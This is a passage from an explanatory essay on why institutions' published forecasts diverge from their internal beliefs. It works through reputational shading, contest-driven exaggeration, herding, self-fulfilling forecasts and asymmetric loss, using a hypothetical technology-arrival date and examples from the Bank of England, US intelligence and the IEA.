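# Strategic and reputational distortion in institutional technology forecasts

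## What an institution believes and what it publishes

Many institutions regularly publish forecasts. Central banks forecast inflation, intelligence agencies assess what rival states will do, energy agencies project how much oil or solar power the world will use, and think tanks estimate when a new technology will arrive. Governments, companies and investors plan around these forecasts without seeing what the institutions believe internally. A published forecast can differ from that internal belief because the people who produce it usually want something besides accuracy. A central bank, for instance, wants the public to trust that inflation will come down.

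Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) observe in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* that forecasters are economic agents who make strategic choices, so readers have to understand their incentives before interpreting their numbers. In their model, the reader infers the forecaster's evidence from the published number, and the forecaster knows this. A forecaster worried about their reputation may then shift the number toward the consensus, while one competing for attention may shift it away.

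### The basic terms and a running example

Suppose an institute forecasts the year a technology will arrive. Before the institute publishes anything, an informed outsider would guess 2040. That guess is the *public view*. It has a standard deviation of 10 years, which puts about two thirds of the probability between 2030 and 2050. The institute also has private evidence, perhaps unpublished test results. Taken alone, this evidence points to 2030, also with a standard deviation of 10 years.

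The institute's *best estimate* is what it believes after combining the two. If both sources follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and their errors are independent, each year counts in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard deviation:

best estimate = (2040/10² + 2030/10²) ÷ (1/10² + 1/10²) = 2035, with a standard deviation of 1/√(1/10² + 1/10²) ≈ 7 years

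If the private evidence were more precise, say with a standard deviation of 5 years, the 2030 figure would count four times as much as the public view and the best estimate would be 2032. Either way, an honest forecast lies between the public view and the private evidence. A forecast of 2035 therefore does not imply that the institute's own evidence points to 2035. A reader who trusts the institute and knows the two precisions can recover the private figure by doubling 2035 and subtracting 2040, which gives 2030.

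*Distortion* is a gap between the published forecast and the best estimate, caused by an incentive other than accuracy. If the institute's best estimate is 2035 but it publishes 2038 because it is afraid of sounding alarmist, the distortion is three years. A reader who trusts the forecast then does the same calculation, gets 2036, and is wrong about the private evidence by six years.

*Honest error* is a gap between the best estimate and what happens, with no intent to mislead. If the institute believes and publishes 2035 but the technology arrives in 2045, it has made an honest error of ten years. With a standard deviation of 7 years, an honest institute misses by ten years or more about one time in six. The two kinds of gap can also cancel. An institute that believes 2035 but publishes 2038 looks accurate if the technology arrives in 2038.

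*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is a fairly weak test because, as Marinovic and colleagues note, a forecaster could pass it by announcing the long-run frequency of rain every day.

The last two terms cause a lot of confusion. A *conditional forecast* holds only if stated assumptions come true, as in "inflation will be 2% in three years if interest rates follow the path that markets expect". A *scenario* is a description of a possible future, often without a probability, such as one in which a war closes a shipping route and the oil price doubles. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November contains both a conditional forecast, its central projection "judged to provide a reasonable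 baseline", and scenarios, one with another sharp rise in energy prices and one with weaker demand.

### From analyst to press release

Many people handle a forecast before it is published. The Bank of England's process is unusually well documented because Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, spent three weeks inside the Bank while it prepared its November 2023 forecast. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) describes a process that starts about six weeks before each quarterly publication.

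An institution's forecast begins with staff analysts, who make small adjustments to the previous forecast as new data arrive. Bernanke criticised this habit because it can hide a real change in the economy. Small revisions are also easier for analysts to defend than large ones. In *Social Interaction, Emotion, and Economic Forecasting*, Reichmann describes economic forecasters as part of a large network of other economists, policymakers and business representatives, and argues that these contacts improve the forecasts. Analysts presumably also learn through these contacts which forecasts would be welcome.

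COMPASS, the Bank's main economic model at the time of the review, held long-run inflation expectations fixed at 2%. That creates a presumption that inflation eventually returns to 2%, the target the Bank has to meet. There are respectable technical reasons for this assumption, but it is convenient for the Bank, and a reader of the final forecast would hardly notice it.

The incentive is easiest to see during review. Three to four weeks before the decision, staff present a provisional forecast to the Monetary Policy Committee, the nine people who set interest rates. The members add their own judgements, which usually carry over into later rounds, so the people who make the policy also edit the forecast that justifies it. Taylor (2026), who sits on the committee, describes one consequence in *Central reservations*. The Bank traditionally based its forecast on the interest rates that markets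 expected. When inflation on that path strayed too far from the target, Taylor writes, the forecast at times needed a "quite material 'judgemental' overlay" to signal the appropriate policy.

Leadership then approves the forecast. At the Bank this is again the committee, which approves it as its "best collective judgement". Bernanke points out that nobody has defined this phrase. Members can disagree in speeches, but they have no formal way to dissent from the forecast. Central Banking's *What is forecasting for?* describes the result as a mash-up of staff and committee views that potentially no one believes in. This is a difficulty for the whole subject, because an institution doesn't have beliefs in the way a person does. Its "best estimate" can only mean the estimate its forecasters would settle on if accuracy were all that mattered to them.

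Finally, the Bank releases the forecast and the Governor holds a press conference. Incentives can also influence which number goes in the first paragraph and which assumption goes in a footnote.

US intelligence agencies use a similar process with a different safeguard. For a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint assessment of a major question, an officer first writes terms of reference that set the key questions. The agencies comment on these terms before drafting begins, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*. Their comments matter because the choice of questions rules out some answers. According to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*, analysts then write a draft, agency representatives review it line by line and attach confidence levels to the main judgements, and the heads of the agencies approve it. An old CIA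 document on the process lists coordination and the exclusion of policymakers from analysis among the main protections of an estimate's integrity, whereas the Bank of England involves its policymakers.

Even when policymakers are kept out of the drafting, an agency's leaders can still intervene afterward. In August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) closed the unit that wrote *Global Trends*, a public long-range forecast that had appeared every four years. According to ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, it did so because the staff of its director, Tulsi Gabbard, had reviewed the 2025 draft and concluded that it broke professional standards to push a political agenda against the president's priorities. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* reported that former White House officials rejected the accusation. Two months earlier,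 Axios' *Scoop* (2025) had described the same dispute over intelligence assessments in general. Officials feared that Gabbard's team would bend the assessments to its politics, and the team said that officials were already doing so. Readers who see only the result of such a review can't tell which side is right.

### Four explanations for one bad forecast

If newspapers report an institute's forecast as 2040 and the technology arrives in 2033, outsiders see a seven-year miss. That miss could have very different causes inside the institute.

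The institute may have lied, believing 2035 and stating 2040 as its view.

An institution may word its forecast cautiously. Suppose its best estimate is 2035, but it writes that the technology is "unlikely before the mid-2030s and could take considerably longer", and journalists report this as 2040. The institution's wording is consistent with its estimate. Whether the caution counts as distortion depends on the reason for it. Vague language is justified if the estimate is very uncertain, for example if it has a standard deviation of 7 years. But the institution may instead want to avoid blame whatever happens. That is an incentive other than accuracy, and it can distort a forecast even if every statement in the forecast is true.

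Readers may also have missed a stated assumption. Suppose an institute publishes a forecast of 2040 "if public funding stays flat", but expects funding to rise. Something similar happened to the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes the annual *World Energy Outlook*. In November 2025 many newspapers reported that the agency expected oil and gas use to keep rising until 2050. Sustainability by Numbers' *Will oil and gas consumption keep rising through 2050?* traced the headlines to just one of the report's scenarios, the Current Policies Scenario. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) had stated explicitly that the agency presents several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast". The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026) gives the assumptions behind the current edition. The Current Policies Scenario assumes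 no change in energy policy beyond what is firmly in place and is deliberately cautious about how fast new technologies spread. The modellers do not try to anticipate breakthroughs such as nuclear fusion. If readers take the scenario's output as the agency's expectation, the mistake is theirs. But an institution still chooses its assumptions, and it can choose one that produces a convenient number even if it states that assumption openly.

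The last possibility is an honest mistake, in which the institute believed its forecast of 2040 and was wrong. The Bank of England's forecasts before the inflation of 2022 seem to be mostly of this kind. For the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), staff reran the August 2021 forecast using the models of the time and the energy prices that later occurred. According to Taylor's summary, the change in energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, together with other global factors, explains much of the error at its peak. Markets had not foreseen those energy prices either.

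### Why transformative technology leaves more room

The Bank forecasts the same few quantities every quarter, no more than three years ahead, and official statistics soon show how accurate the forecasts were. That limits how far an incentive can distort them before someone notices.

The institute in the running example works under no such limit. If it publishes in 2026, its own best estimate puts the outcome nine years away. By then the authors may well have moved on, and the sponsor will have long since used the report. "Arrival" could also mean a laboratory demonstration, a first commercial sale or use by most firms. Those dates might lie a decade apart, so the institute can pick whichever one makes its forecast look best. The technology also arrives only once, and nobody can check calibration on a single event. With a best estimate of 2035 and a standard deviation of 7 years, any arrival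 up to 2049 falls within two standard deviations. A distortion of three years is less than half of one standard deviation, so no single outcome could reveal it.

### Forecasts that fulfil or defeat themselves

A further problem is that a forecast can change the thing it predicts. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton contrasts this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit (quoted on the web page *Self-fulfilling prophecy*). Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds the condition that at least some of the people involved fail to see their own part in it, as when the depositors think the rumour was right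 all along.

A forecast of a new technology can affect when the technology arrives. Suppose an institute would expect a technology in 2035 if it published that date, but it publishes 2030 to attract attention. If the early date attracts investment, and each year of exaggeration brings the expected arrival forward by half a year, the institute can expect the technology in mid-2032. Its forecast would then be off by two and a half years instead of five, so the error would show only half of the distortion. If the early date instead causes alarm and leads to regulation that delays the technology by half a year for each year of exaggeration, the expected arrival moves to mid-2037 and the error grows to seven and a half years.

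*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which the first of these effects appeared. Participants made the same kind of choice in five rounds, and after each round they saw an AI system's prediction, their own choice and the outcome. The system never updated its predictions, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people adapted their behaviour to it. Someone who saw only its track record would have thought the system was learning.

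The opposite effect is just as hard to spot. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) considers a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, that gives one outcome an 85% chance before the other outcome happens. It is tempting to call this a forecasting error. But the price may have summed up the available information correctly and also made the favourite's supporters complacent. (Or the 15% outcome simply came up, as it should about one time in seven.)

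*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts a debate among economists, dating to the 1920s, about whether forecasts can be accurate when they influence the outcome. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a forecast can exist that accounts for its own influence and is still correct on average. In the running example with investment, that forecast is 2035, the only year that comes true when it is forecast.

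Publishing an accurate forecast is harder when it can trigger a sudden reaction. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified Covid example in which every probability the forecaster could announce turns out wrong. If the forecast probability of many infections is above 50%, the government orders social distancing and infections stay low. If it is 50% or below, the government does nothing and infections soar.

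Perdomo proves that forecasters can get around even this by choosing at random between forecasts, and that they can efficiently find a method for doing so. But the forecasts may be worthless. In the Covid case, the forecaster could toss a coin to choose between 49% and 51%. Many infections would then follow about half the time, so the record would look well calibrated to anyone who rounds the forecasts to the nearest ten per cent, even though the public would have learned nothing from them.

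This influence also gives institutions a motive to consider a forecast's effects as well as its accuracy when deciding what to publish. Bernanke notes that clear communication by a central bank can help hold down inflation expectations, making a self-fulfilling spiral of wages and prices less likely. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide system to forecast the technological singularity (the point at which machine intelligence would far exceed human intelligence), raises the same issue with much larger stakes. A widely trusted pessimistic forecast could cause panic or resignation and so bring about the future it describes. If governments acted on the forecast instead, they could prevent that future, and the system could lose its credibility because its forecast had turned out wrong.

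*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* shows why publishing conditional forecasts can work when a forecast influences its own outcome. A Covid forecaster who announces "many infections without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the government does. But this holds only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action it names. If an institute predicts that a technology will arrive in "2031 if public funding doubles, 2038 if it stays flat", private investors encouraged by the 2031 date might still bring both dates forward.

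## Forecasting to protect a reputation and forecasting to stand out

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, built two models in which readers cannot take professional forecasts at face value. Some economists have argued that readers can, because a forecaster who wants a reputation for accuracy will publish the forecast with the smallest expected error. The institute in the running example believes that the technology will arrive in 2035, so by this argument it would publish 2035.

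A forecaster who wants to seem well informed moves the forecast from the best estimate toward the public view, which is called *shading*. A forecaster who wants to win a contest makes a forecast that is further from the public view than the best estimate is, which is called *exaggeration*. Neither forecaster cares when the technology arrives or what anyone does about it.

### Seeming well informed

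In the first model, a forecaster wants readers to think it has good private evidence. At the outset, nobody, including the forecaster, knows how good the evidence is. The forecaster publishes a forecast, the outcome becomes known, and readers revise their opinion of the forecaster.

Anyone could have supplied the public view, so readers who want to judge the institute's own evidence have to remove that view from the forecast. If they assume the institute is honest, they can work out that its forecast of 2035 means its own evidence alone implied 2030. When the technology arrives, they compare 2030 with the actual date.

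The institute can foresee all this. It expects the technology in 2035, so it expects readers to find its evidence five years too early. It would look better if they thought its evidence had pointed to 2035. To give that impression, it has to publish what an honest institute with evidence at 2035 would publish, which is the midpoint between 2035 and the public view:

published forecast = (2035 + 2040) ÷ 2 = 2037.5

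More generally, if an honest forecaster would put weight h on its private evidence, this forecaster puts weight h² on it. Here h is 0.5, so the private evidence gets a weight of 0.25 and the public view gets 0.75.

Shading its forecast helps the institute. It cuts the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the evidence readers infer and the actual arrival date to 7.1 years, from 8.7 years if the institute were honest. It also raises the typical error of the published forecast from 7.1 to 7.5 years, but readers don't judge the institute on that error.

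For a given piece of evidence, shading is largest when the evidence and the public view are equally precise, as they are here. If the private evidence had a standard deviation of 5 years instead of 10, the institute would publish 2033.6 when its honest forecast was 2032. With a standard deviation of 20 years, it would publish 2039.6 when its honest forecast was 2038. The institute has no incentive to shade its forecast if the evidence is perfect or if there is no prior public view.

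Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that a forecaster would report its best estimate if readers committed themselves to scoring the published number against the outcome, or if they mistook the forecast for the raw evidence. Shading the forecast benefits the forecaster only when readers can work back from it to the evidence but still trust the forecaster to be honest.

*Reputational cheap talk*, a companion paper by Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), shows that the problem extends well beyond the bell curves. "Cheap talk" is economists' term for messages that cost nothing to send. When evidence can take any value on a continuous scale, forecasters report honestly only in special cases, such as when there is no public view, or when the evidence is either exactly right or pure noise. In the second case, no answer other than the one the evidence gives has any chance of being exactly right. Forecasters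 can also be honest when the evidence and the outcome each have only two possible values, as long as the public view doesn't favour one outcome too strongly.

### When readers catch on

A forecast of 2037.5 misleads only readers who expect an honest forecast. If readers learn that the institute gives its evidence a weight of 0.25, they can undo the shading and work out that the evidence points to 2030. The institute then has to forecast 2038.75 to make its evidence look like 2035 again. Once readers learn that rule, it has to forecast about 2039.4. Each round halves the remaining distance to 2040.

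The institute would always want to imitate an institute with slightly different evidence, so no rule that lets readers recover the exact evidence can last. A vague forecast can last, and in the simplest version the institute says only whether its evidence points to an earlier or a later date than the public view. An institute whose evidence points to 2030 and one whose evidence points to 2039 both say "earlier". Neither gains by saying "later", because both think an early arrival is more likely, and "earlier" will look better if the technology does arrive early.

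In the running example, the formula in *The strategy of professional forecasting* implies that readers should take "earlier" to mean 2034.4 on average and "later" to mean 2045.6. These estimates are unbiased, but their typical error is 8.3 years, compared with 7.1 for an honest numerical forecast and 10 with no forecast. Asking the institute to be more specific wouldn't help, because readers would have no reason to believe the extra detail.

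This gives a second explanation for vague forecasts, besides the wish to avoid blame. It also implies that caring about one's reputation as a forecaster makes one a worse forecaster. Ottaviani and Sørensen mention a 1995 report in *The Economist* that a sample of London dustmen, who presumably had no forecasting reputation to protect, had done surprisingly well at predicting the economy.

Actual readers are probably somewhere between trusting and fully aware, in which case some shading persists. It can also persist if the forecaster cares about its reputation and also directly about the published number.

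### Winning alone

In the second model, forecasters compete for a prize instead of being carefully judged by readers. The *Wall Street Journal*, for instance, has run a twice-yearly contest among economic forecasters and written up the winner. People remember who came first more easily than how large everyone's errors were, so the best forecaster can gain far more than one who was nearly as good.

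In the model, a very large number of forecasters publish at the same time. Each has private evidence of the same quality. Whoever is closest to the outcome wins, and forecasters who tie share the prize. The value of publishing a given year is therefore

chance that this year is right ÷ number of rivals who also named it, if it is right

Suppose all the rivals are honest. They each give the public view half the weight, so their forecasts cluster around 2040. Many of them will share the prize if the technology arrives in 2040, but few will if it arrives in 2030.

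The institute's best estimate is 2035. If it publishes 2034 instead, its chance of being right falls by only 1%, because a bell curve is almost flat at its peak, while the number of rivals it would share a win with falls by about 5%. Choosing a still earlier date improves its prospects until 2030, where its chance of being right is 22% lower than at 2035 but there are 31% fewer winners. Its private evidence alone points to 2030, so one strategic institute among honest rivals would publish its raw private evidence.

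The rivals can reason the same way, though. If they all published their raw evidence, they would no longer cluster around 2040. The institute would then gain nothing by moving away from 2040, and its best response would be to publish its honest forecast of 2035. The stable outcome lies between these two cases.

To find it, let C be the weight that every rival gives its private evidence. Let τ be the precision of that evidence and ν the precision of the public view. If the technology arrives in year x, the rivals' forecasts centre on Cx + (1 − C) × 2040 and have a variance of C²/τ. The density of rivals who named exactly year x is then proportional to

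exp[−τ(1 − C)²(x − 2040)² ÷ 2C²]

which is largest at 2040. The institute divides its own probability curve for the arrival date by this expression and picks the year with the highest ratio. That year puts the following weight on its private evidence:

B = τ ÷ [τ + ν − τ(1 − C)²/C²]

In equilibrium the institute does what its rivals do, so B equals C. The equation then simplifies to νC² = τ(1 − C). With equal precisions this is C² + C − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is C = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618. An honest institute would use 0.5. The contest forecast is

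0.618 × 2030 + 0.382 × 2040 ≈ 2033.8

The institute exaggerates by a little over a year. Unlike the vague forecasts in the reputation model, its forecast of 2033.8 still contains all of its evidence. A reader who knew about the contest could recover that evidence, but one who took the forecast as honest would conclude that the evidence pointed to 2027.6.

Forecasters in a contest exaggerate more, relative to what they know, when their evidence is weaker. If the private evidence has a standard deviation of 5 years, the contest weight is 0.83 and the honest weight is 0.80. At 20 years, the weights are 0.39 and 0.20, so the forecaster gives the evidence almost twice the weight it deserves. As the evidence becomes worthless, the forecasts spread out to cover the same range as the public's uncertainty instead of collapsing onto 2040. Wide disagreement in a contest is therefore weak evidence that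 the forecasters know different things.

### Both motives at once

Most forecasters presumably want to be respected and also to be noticed. Marinovic and colleagues combine the two models by giving a forecaster both payoffs and letting θ stand for the weight on reputation divided by the weight on the contest. The forecaster's weight on private evidence is then

α(θ) = [√(τ² + 4ντ − 8θν²/(τ + ν)) − τ] ÷ 2ν

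When θ is zero, only the contest counts and the formula gives the contest weight. Raising θ lowers the weight. If time in the running example is measured in decades, both standard deviations are 1, so τ and ν are 1 as well. The formula then gives these forecasts:

| θ | Reputation's share of the total weight | Weight on private evidence | Published forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.618 | 2033.8 |
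| 1/4 | 20% | 0.5 | 2035 |
| 1/2 | 33% | 0.366 | 2036.3 |
| 3/4 | 43% | 0.207 | 2037.9 |
| just under 1 | just under 50% | near 0 | near 2040 |

The two pulls cancel at θ = τν ÷ 2(τ + ν), which is 1/4 here. An institute at that point publishes its best estimate even though it doesn't value accuracy for its own sake. But this balance is a coincidence, and slightly more press attention or fear of embarrassment would end it. The 20% share also depends on how the two payoffs are measured in the model, so it isn't a guide to designing an institution.

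The formula holds only while θ is below τ(τ + ν) ÷ 2ν, which is 1 in the example. Beyond that point, forecasters worry so much about reputation that they can no longer give precise forecasts, only vague ones, as in the pure reputation model.

Neither shading nor exaggeration makes forecasts too early or too late on average. If the institute's evidence had pointed to 2050, its best estimate would have been 2045 and shading would have produced 2042.5, which is too early. For forecasters with a sponsor or a cause, however, Marinovic and colleagues assume a reward for leaning in one direction, which shifts every forecast that way by the same amount. If the shift is two years earlier and shading and exaggeration cancel out, the institute publishes 2033 when its best estimate is 2035, and 2043 when its best estimate is 2045.

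Stock analysts are the best-documented case of this kind. Their employers often want investment-banking business from the companies the analysts cover. Marinovic and colleagues cite a study by Hong and Kubik in which more optimistic analysts had more successful careers than equally accurate but less optimistic ones. They also cite a study that found less bias where more analysts competed. Competition may therefore reduce partisan bias, even though contests make forecasters exaggerate.

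### Following the first forecast

In both of Ottaviani and Sørensen's models, forecasters publish at the same time. Forecasts of a new technology usually come out one after another, and later authors have read the earlier forecasts.

Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about their reputation sometimes copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial evidence of their own. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest in projects with the same unknown prospects. Each manager is either smart, and receives informative evidence, or dumb, and receives only noise. Neither knows which type they are.

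Scharfstein and Stein also assumed that smart managers tend to see the same evidence and therefore make the same mistakes. If the second manager contradicts the first, both look more likely to be dumb. If the second manager copies the first and the investment fails, they can at least "share the blame", as Smirnov and Starkov (2026) put it in *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*.

In a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that herding can occur without these shared mistakes. Scharfstein and Stein had thought the mistakes were necessary because they had also assumed a very particular starting point, which in the symmetric version of the model is an exactly even chance of success.

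Suppose instead that everyone gives the investment a 60% chance of success and that each manager's evidence is right 70% of the time. The first manager gets good news and invests, which raises everyone's estimate to 78%. The second manager gets bad news, which lowers that manager's estimate to 60%. Success is still more likely than failure, so a manager who wants to turn out right invests anyway.

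The second manager would have invested whether the news was good or bad, so observers learn nothing from that decision. Every later manager is then in the same position as the second, so a hundred investments could rest on one piece of good news.

Unlike copying, shading doesn't require an earlier forecast. If ten institutes each shade toward 2040, their forecasts are all a bit conservative but still reflect ten sets of evidence, whereas if nine of them copy the first, the ten together provide about as much evidence as one.

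### Forecasters who know their own skill

The case for shading assumes that forecasters know no more about their own ability than readers do. If they know more, the predicted effect can reverse.

Better evidence justifies a bolder forecast, such as 2032 instead of 2035. If readers don't know how good the institute's evidence is, the institute can seem better informed than it is by publishing 2032. *The strategy of professional forecasting* concludes that forecasters who want to seem accurate will be conservative if they don't know their own ability and will exaggerate if they know it well enough.

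The size of this effect depends on how precise the public view is. According to Marinovic and colleagues, a forecaster gains little by departing far from a very uncertain public view, so the incentive to shade tends to be stronger. When the public view is precise, a bold departure from it is a stronger signal of skill. *Reputational cheap talk* adds that the distortion also depends on what readers think they are getting. If they expect the raw evidence, even forecasters who know their ability shade, though the abler ones shade less. If they expect a best estimate, these forecasters exaggerate.

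One might therefore expect young forecasters to be cautious and older ones, who have learned how good they are, to be bold. Marinovic and colleagues cite a study by Lamont in which older and more established economic forecasters did make more extreme forecasts, which were also less accurate. But they also cite a model by Prendergast and Stole that predicts the opposite for someone who returns to the same question repeatedly. In the model, such a person starts out bold to look well informed and later resists large revisions, which would suggest that the first answer rested on poor evidence. An institute that publishes a new edition of the same technology forecast every year is in that position.

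Knowing their own skill can also affect when forecasters speak. Smirnov and Starkov consider an analyst who can make one prediction about a single future event, at any time before it happens. Competent analysts learn the outcome at some random point, or never, while incompetent ones ("quacks") can only guess. In their model, early predictions are more informative than late ones, because competent analysts would otherwise hold back what they know.

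Any prediction lowers an analyst's reputation until the event happens, while a silent analyst's reputation gradually rises. Quacks accept that loss only if a top reputation pays disproportionately well, for example through consulting contracts. Otherwise, the only possible outcome is that all analysts report on the same date. The model suits one-off events better than most models do, but it assumes that a competent analyst who makes a prediction is certain to be right, and nobody has evidence good enough for that about a technology nine years away.

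### A laboratory test

Outside a laboratory, researchers can rarely see what a forecaster privately knew. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) avoided this problem by giving participants their private evidence as coloured balls.

Each ball had a blue or orange shell hiding a blue or orange core, which stood for the outcome. The shell's color always matched the core's in an "informative" urn and was unrelated to it in an "uninformative" one. Both urns were equally likely, and nobody knew which one a ball had come from.

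One participant, the reporter, learned the colour of the shell and announced a colour. Another, the evaluator, heard the announcement, saw the core and estimated the probability that the urn was informative. The higher this estimate was, the more the reporter earned, up to one euro a round. The evaluator earned more for being accurate. To keep the game simple, the experimenters let the reporter lie only by calling an orange shell blue.

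They varied how strongly the public view favoured blue by making either 6 or 8 of the 10 cores in each urn blue, depending on the round. With 6 blue cores, a reporter who sees an orange shell should put the chance of an orange core at 67%, and does better by reporting honestly, provided that the evaluator trusts the reporter. With 8, the core is still more likely to be blue (57%) even when the shell is orange, so the reporter does better by saying "blue" whatever the shell's colour. In theory, the better strategy switches from honest reporting to always saying "blue" when 75% of the cores are blue.

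The main sessions had 94 participants, who each played 64 rounds with changing partners. Before each ball was shown, the reporter chose between telling the truth and always saying "blue". Experienced reporters chose the truth 49% of the time with 6 blue cores and 37% of the time with 8, a statistically significant difference in the predicted direction. Yet even where honesty was slightly more profitable, reporters chose it only about half the time.

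The averages combine reporters who behaved quite differently. About 41% mostly misreported in both conditions, and 30% mostly told the truth in both, perhaps because they dislike lying. Only 15% switched in the way the theory describes.

The evaluators did worse. Reporters lied more often with 8 blue cores, so evaluators should have judged a wrong "blue" announcement less harshly in that case, but they judged it more harshly. After such an announcement, they put the chance of an informative urn at 30% on average, when the reporters' behaviour justified 44%. They seem to have assumed that accurate reports were honest and inaccurate ones were lies.

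Meloso and colleagues then replaced the evaluators with computers. When the computers were programmed to always treat reports as truthful, truthful choices rose by 17 percentage points with 6 blue cores and hardly changed with 8. When the computers were programmed to start with no assumption about whether reports were truthful and to learn from experience, reporters behaved much as they had with human evaluators. Honesty seems to be worthwhile for reporters when evaluators trust them, but that trust is hard to establish.

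This is good evidence that people hide surprising information to protect a reputation, and that they do it more when the public already leans strongly one way. It doesn't test the contest model. Estimates based on real economic forecasts, where forecasters have both contest and reputational incentives, have more often pointed to exaggeration.

### How well this fits a one-off technology

Like the forecaster in these models, an institute that forecasts a new technology has evidence that readers can't see, and readers judge it by what it publishes. But several of the models' other assumptions fit such an institute badly.

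Arrival dates don't follow a bell curve. If the institute publishes in 2026, the public view in the running example assigns about 8% probability to years that have already passed and none to the technology never arriving. The figures 2037.5 and 2033.8 are therefore a much more reliable guide to the direction of each pull than to its size. The main versions of the models also assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, which is doubtful when a forecast can attract investment.

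Forecasters may not share a public view. Before looking at its own evidence, one institute might start from 2030 and another from 2050. Marinovic and colleagues note that such differences can make forecasts look exaggerated even when every forecaster is honest.

In the contest model, the outcome decides the winner, so the chance of being right keeps forecasts from going to extremes. But a technology institute gets much of its attention on the day it publishes, long before anyone can check the forecast. If the reward comes before the outcome is known, that restraint is weaker and the exaggeration could be much larger than a year. The model also assumes infinitely many rivals, and its results may not hold for a field with only a handful of institutes, because the results of such games can depend heavily on the number of players.

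The long wait for the outcome also matters for reputation. An institute whose evidence points to 2030 forecasts 2037.5 instead of repeating the public view of 2040 only because readers will eventually see the outcome. Marinovic and colleagues note that if readers never saw it, a forecaster who cared only about reputation would repeat the public view. For staff who will have moved on by 2035, the incentive is much the same as if readers never saw the outcome. Until the outcome is known, readers can compare the institute only with other forecasters, which gives it another reason to stay close to them.

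That reasoning again assumes the institute doesn't know how good its evidence is. In Prendergast and Stole's model, managers do know, observers never check the outcome, and the managers start by exaggerating. So a distant outcome can push a forecast in either direction. A company forecasting its own product probably has a good idea of how good its evidence is, but an institute reviewing other people's laboratory results, for a kind of technology it has never forecast, probably doesn't.

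## When a false alarm costs more than a missed warning

An institute that forecasts a technology for 2035 may fear a false alarm more than a missed warning. If the technology has not arrived by then, the institute has raised a false alarm, and critics can quote the date back at it for years. If the technology arrives in 2030, the institute has missed a warning, but so has nearly everyone else, because most people expected it in 2040.

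Economists call it *asymmetric loss* when an error in one direction harms the forecaster more than an equal error in the other. It can distort a forecast even if no reader tries to work out the institute's private evidence and no rival competes for attention.

### The cheapest forecast

Suppose the institute loses two units of money or reputation for each year its forecast is too early, and one unit for each year it is too late. The institute believes the technology has an even chance of arriving after 2035. If it moves its forecast slightly later than 2035, it is equally likely to save two units per year of movement or lose one, so on average it gains.

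Moving later keeps paying until the chance of a still later arrival has fallen to one third. At that point the expected saving (1/3 × 2) equals the expected loss (2/3 × 1). On a bell curve with its middle at 2035 and a standard deviation of 7.1 years, this happens 0.43 standard deviations above the middle:

cheapest forecast = 2035 + 0.43 × 7.1 ≈ 2038

For the general rule, let a be the cost of each year too early and b the cost of each year too late. Moving the forecast f later changes the expected cost at the rate

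b × P(arrival before f) − a × P(arrival after f)

The cost is lowest where this is zero, which means

P(arrival before f) = a ÷ (a + b)

Statisticians call a point defined in this way a *quantile*. The rule works for a belief distribution of any shape, provided that costs rise in proportion to the size of the error. In the running example it gives these forecasts:

| Cost of a year too early : a year too late | Chance of arrival by the published date | Published forecast |
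|---|---|---|
| 1 : 2 | 1/3 | 2032 |
| 1 : 1 | 1/2 | 2035 |
| 2 : 1 | 2/3 | 2038 |
| 4 : 1 | 4/5 | 2041 |
| 9 : 1 | 9/10 | 2044 |

If a false alarm does the institute four times as much harm as a missed warning, it publishes a date later than the public view of 2040, although its own evidence points to 2030. Shading the forecast toward the public view would never take it past 2040. Like a sponsor's influence, the unequal harm pushes every forecast in the same direction, in this case later. If a false alarm were twice as harmful, a best estimate of 2045 would become 2048.

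The more uncertain a forecaster is, the more years it adds to its best estimate. The institute would add two years instead of three if its private evidence had a standard deviation of 5 years instead of 10. A forecaster who was certain would add nothing. This kind of caution can therefore shift forecasts most for distant technologies, about which everyone is unsure.

Publishing 2038 instead of 2035 reduces the institute's expected loss by only 9%. It also raises the average error from 5.6 to 6.2 years, and the institute believes there is a two-in-three chance that 2038 will prove too late.

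### Working out the costs from past errors

Outsiders can't observe how much an error harms an institution, but they can use its past forecasts to infer which errors it tries hardest to avoid. If two thirds of a long series of forecasts turn out too high, the forecaster has behaved as though forecasting too low were twice as bad as forecasting too high. Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, developed this idea into a statistical method that searches a family of possible loss functions for the one under which the observed forecasts would have been rational.

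In the version that later studies of central banks use, a number α between 0 and 1 describes the asymmetry:

- cost = α × |error|ᵖ if the outcome is above the forecast
- cost = (1 − α) × |error|ᵖ if the outcome is below the forecast

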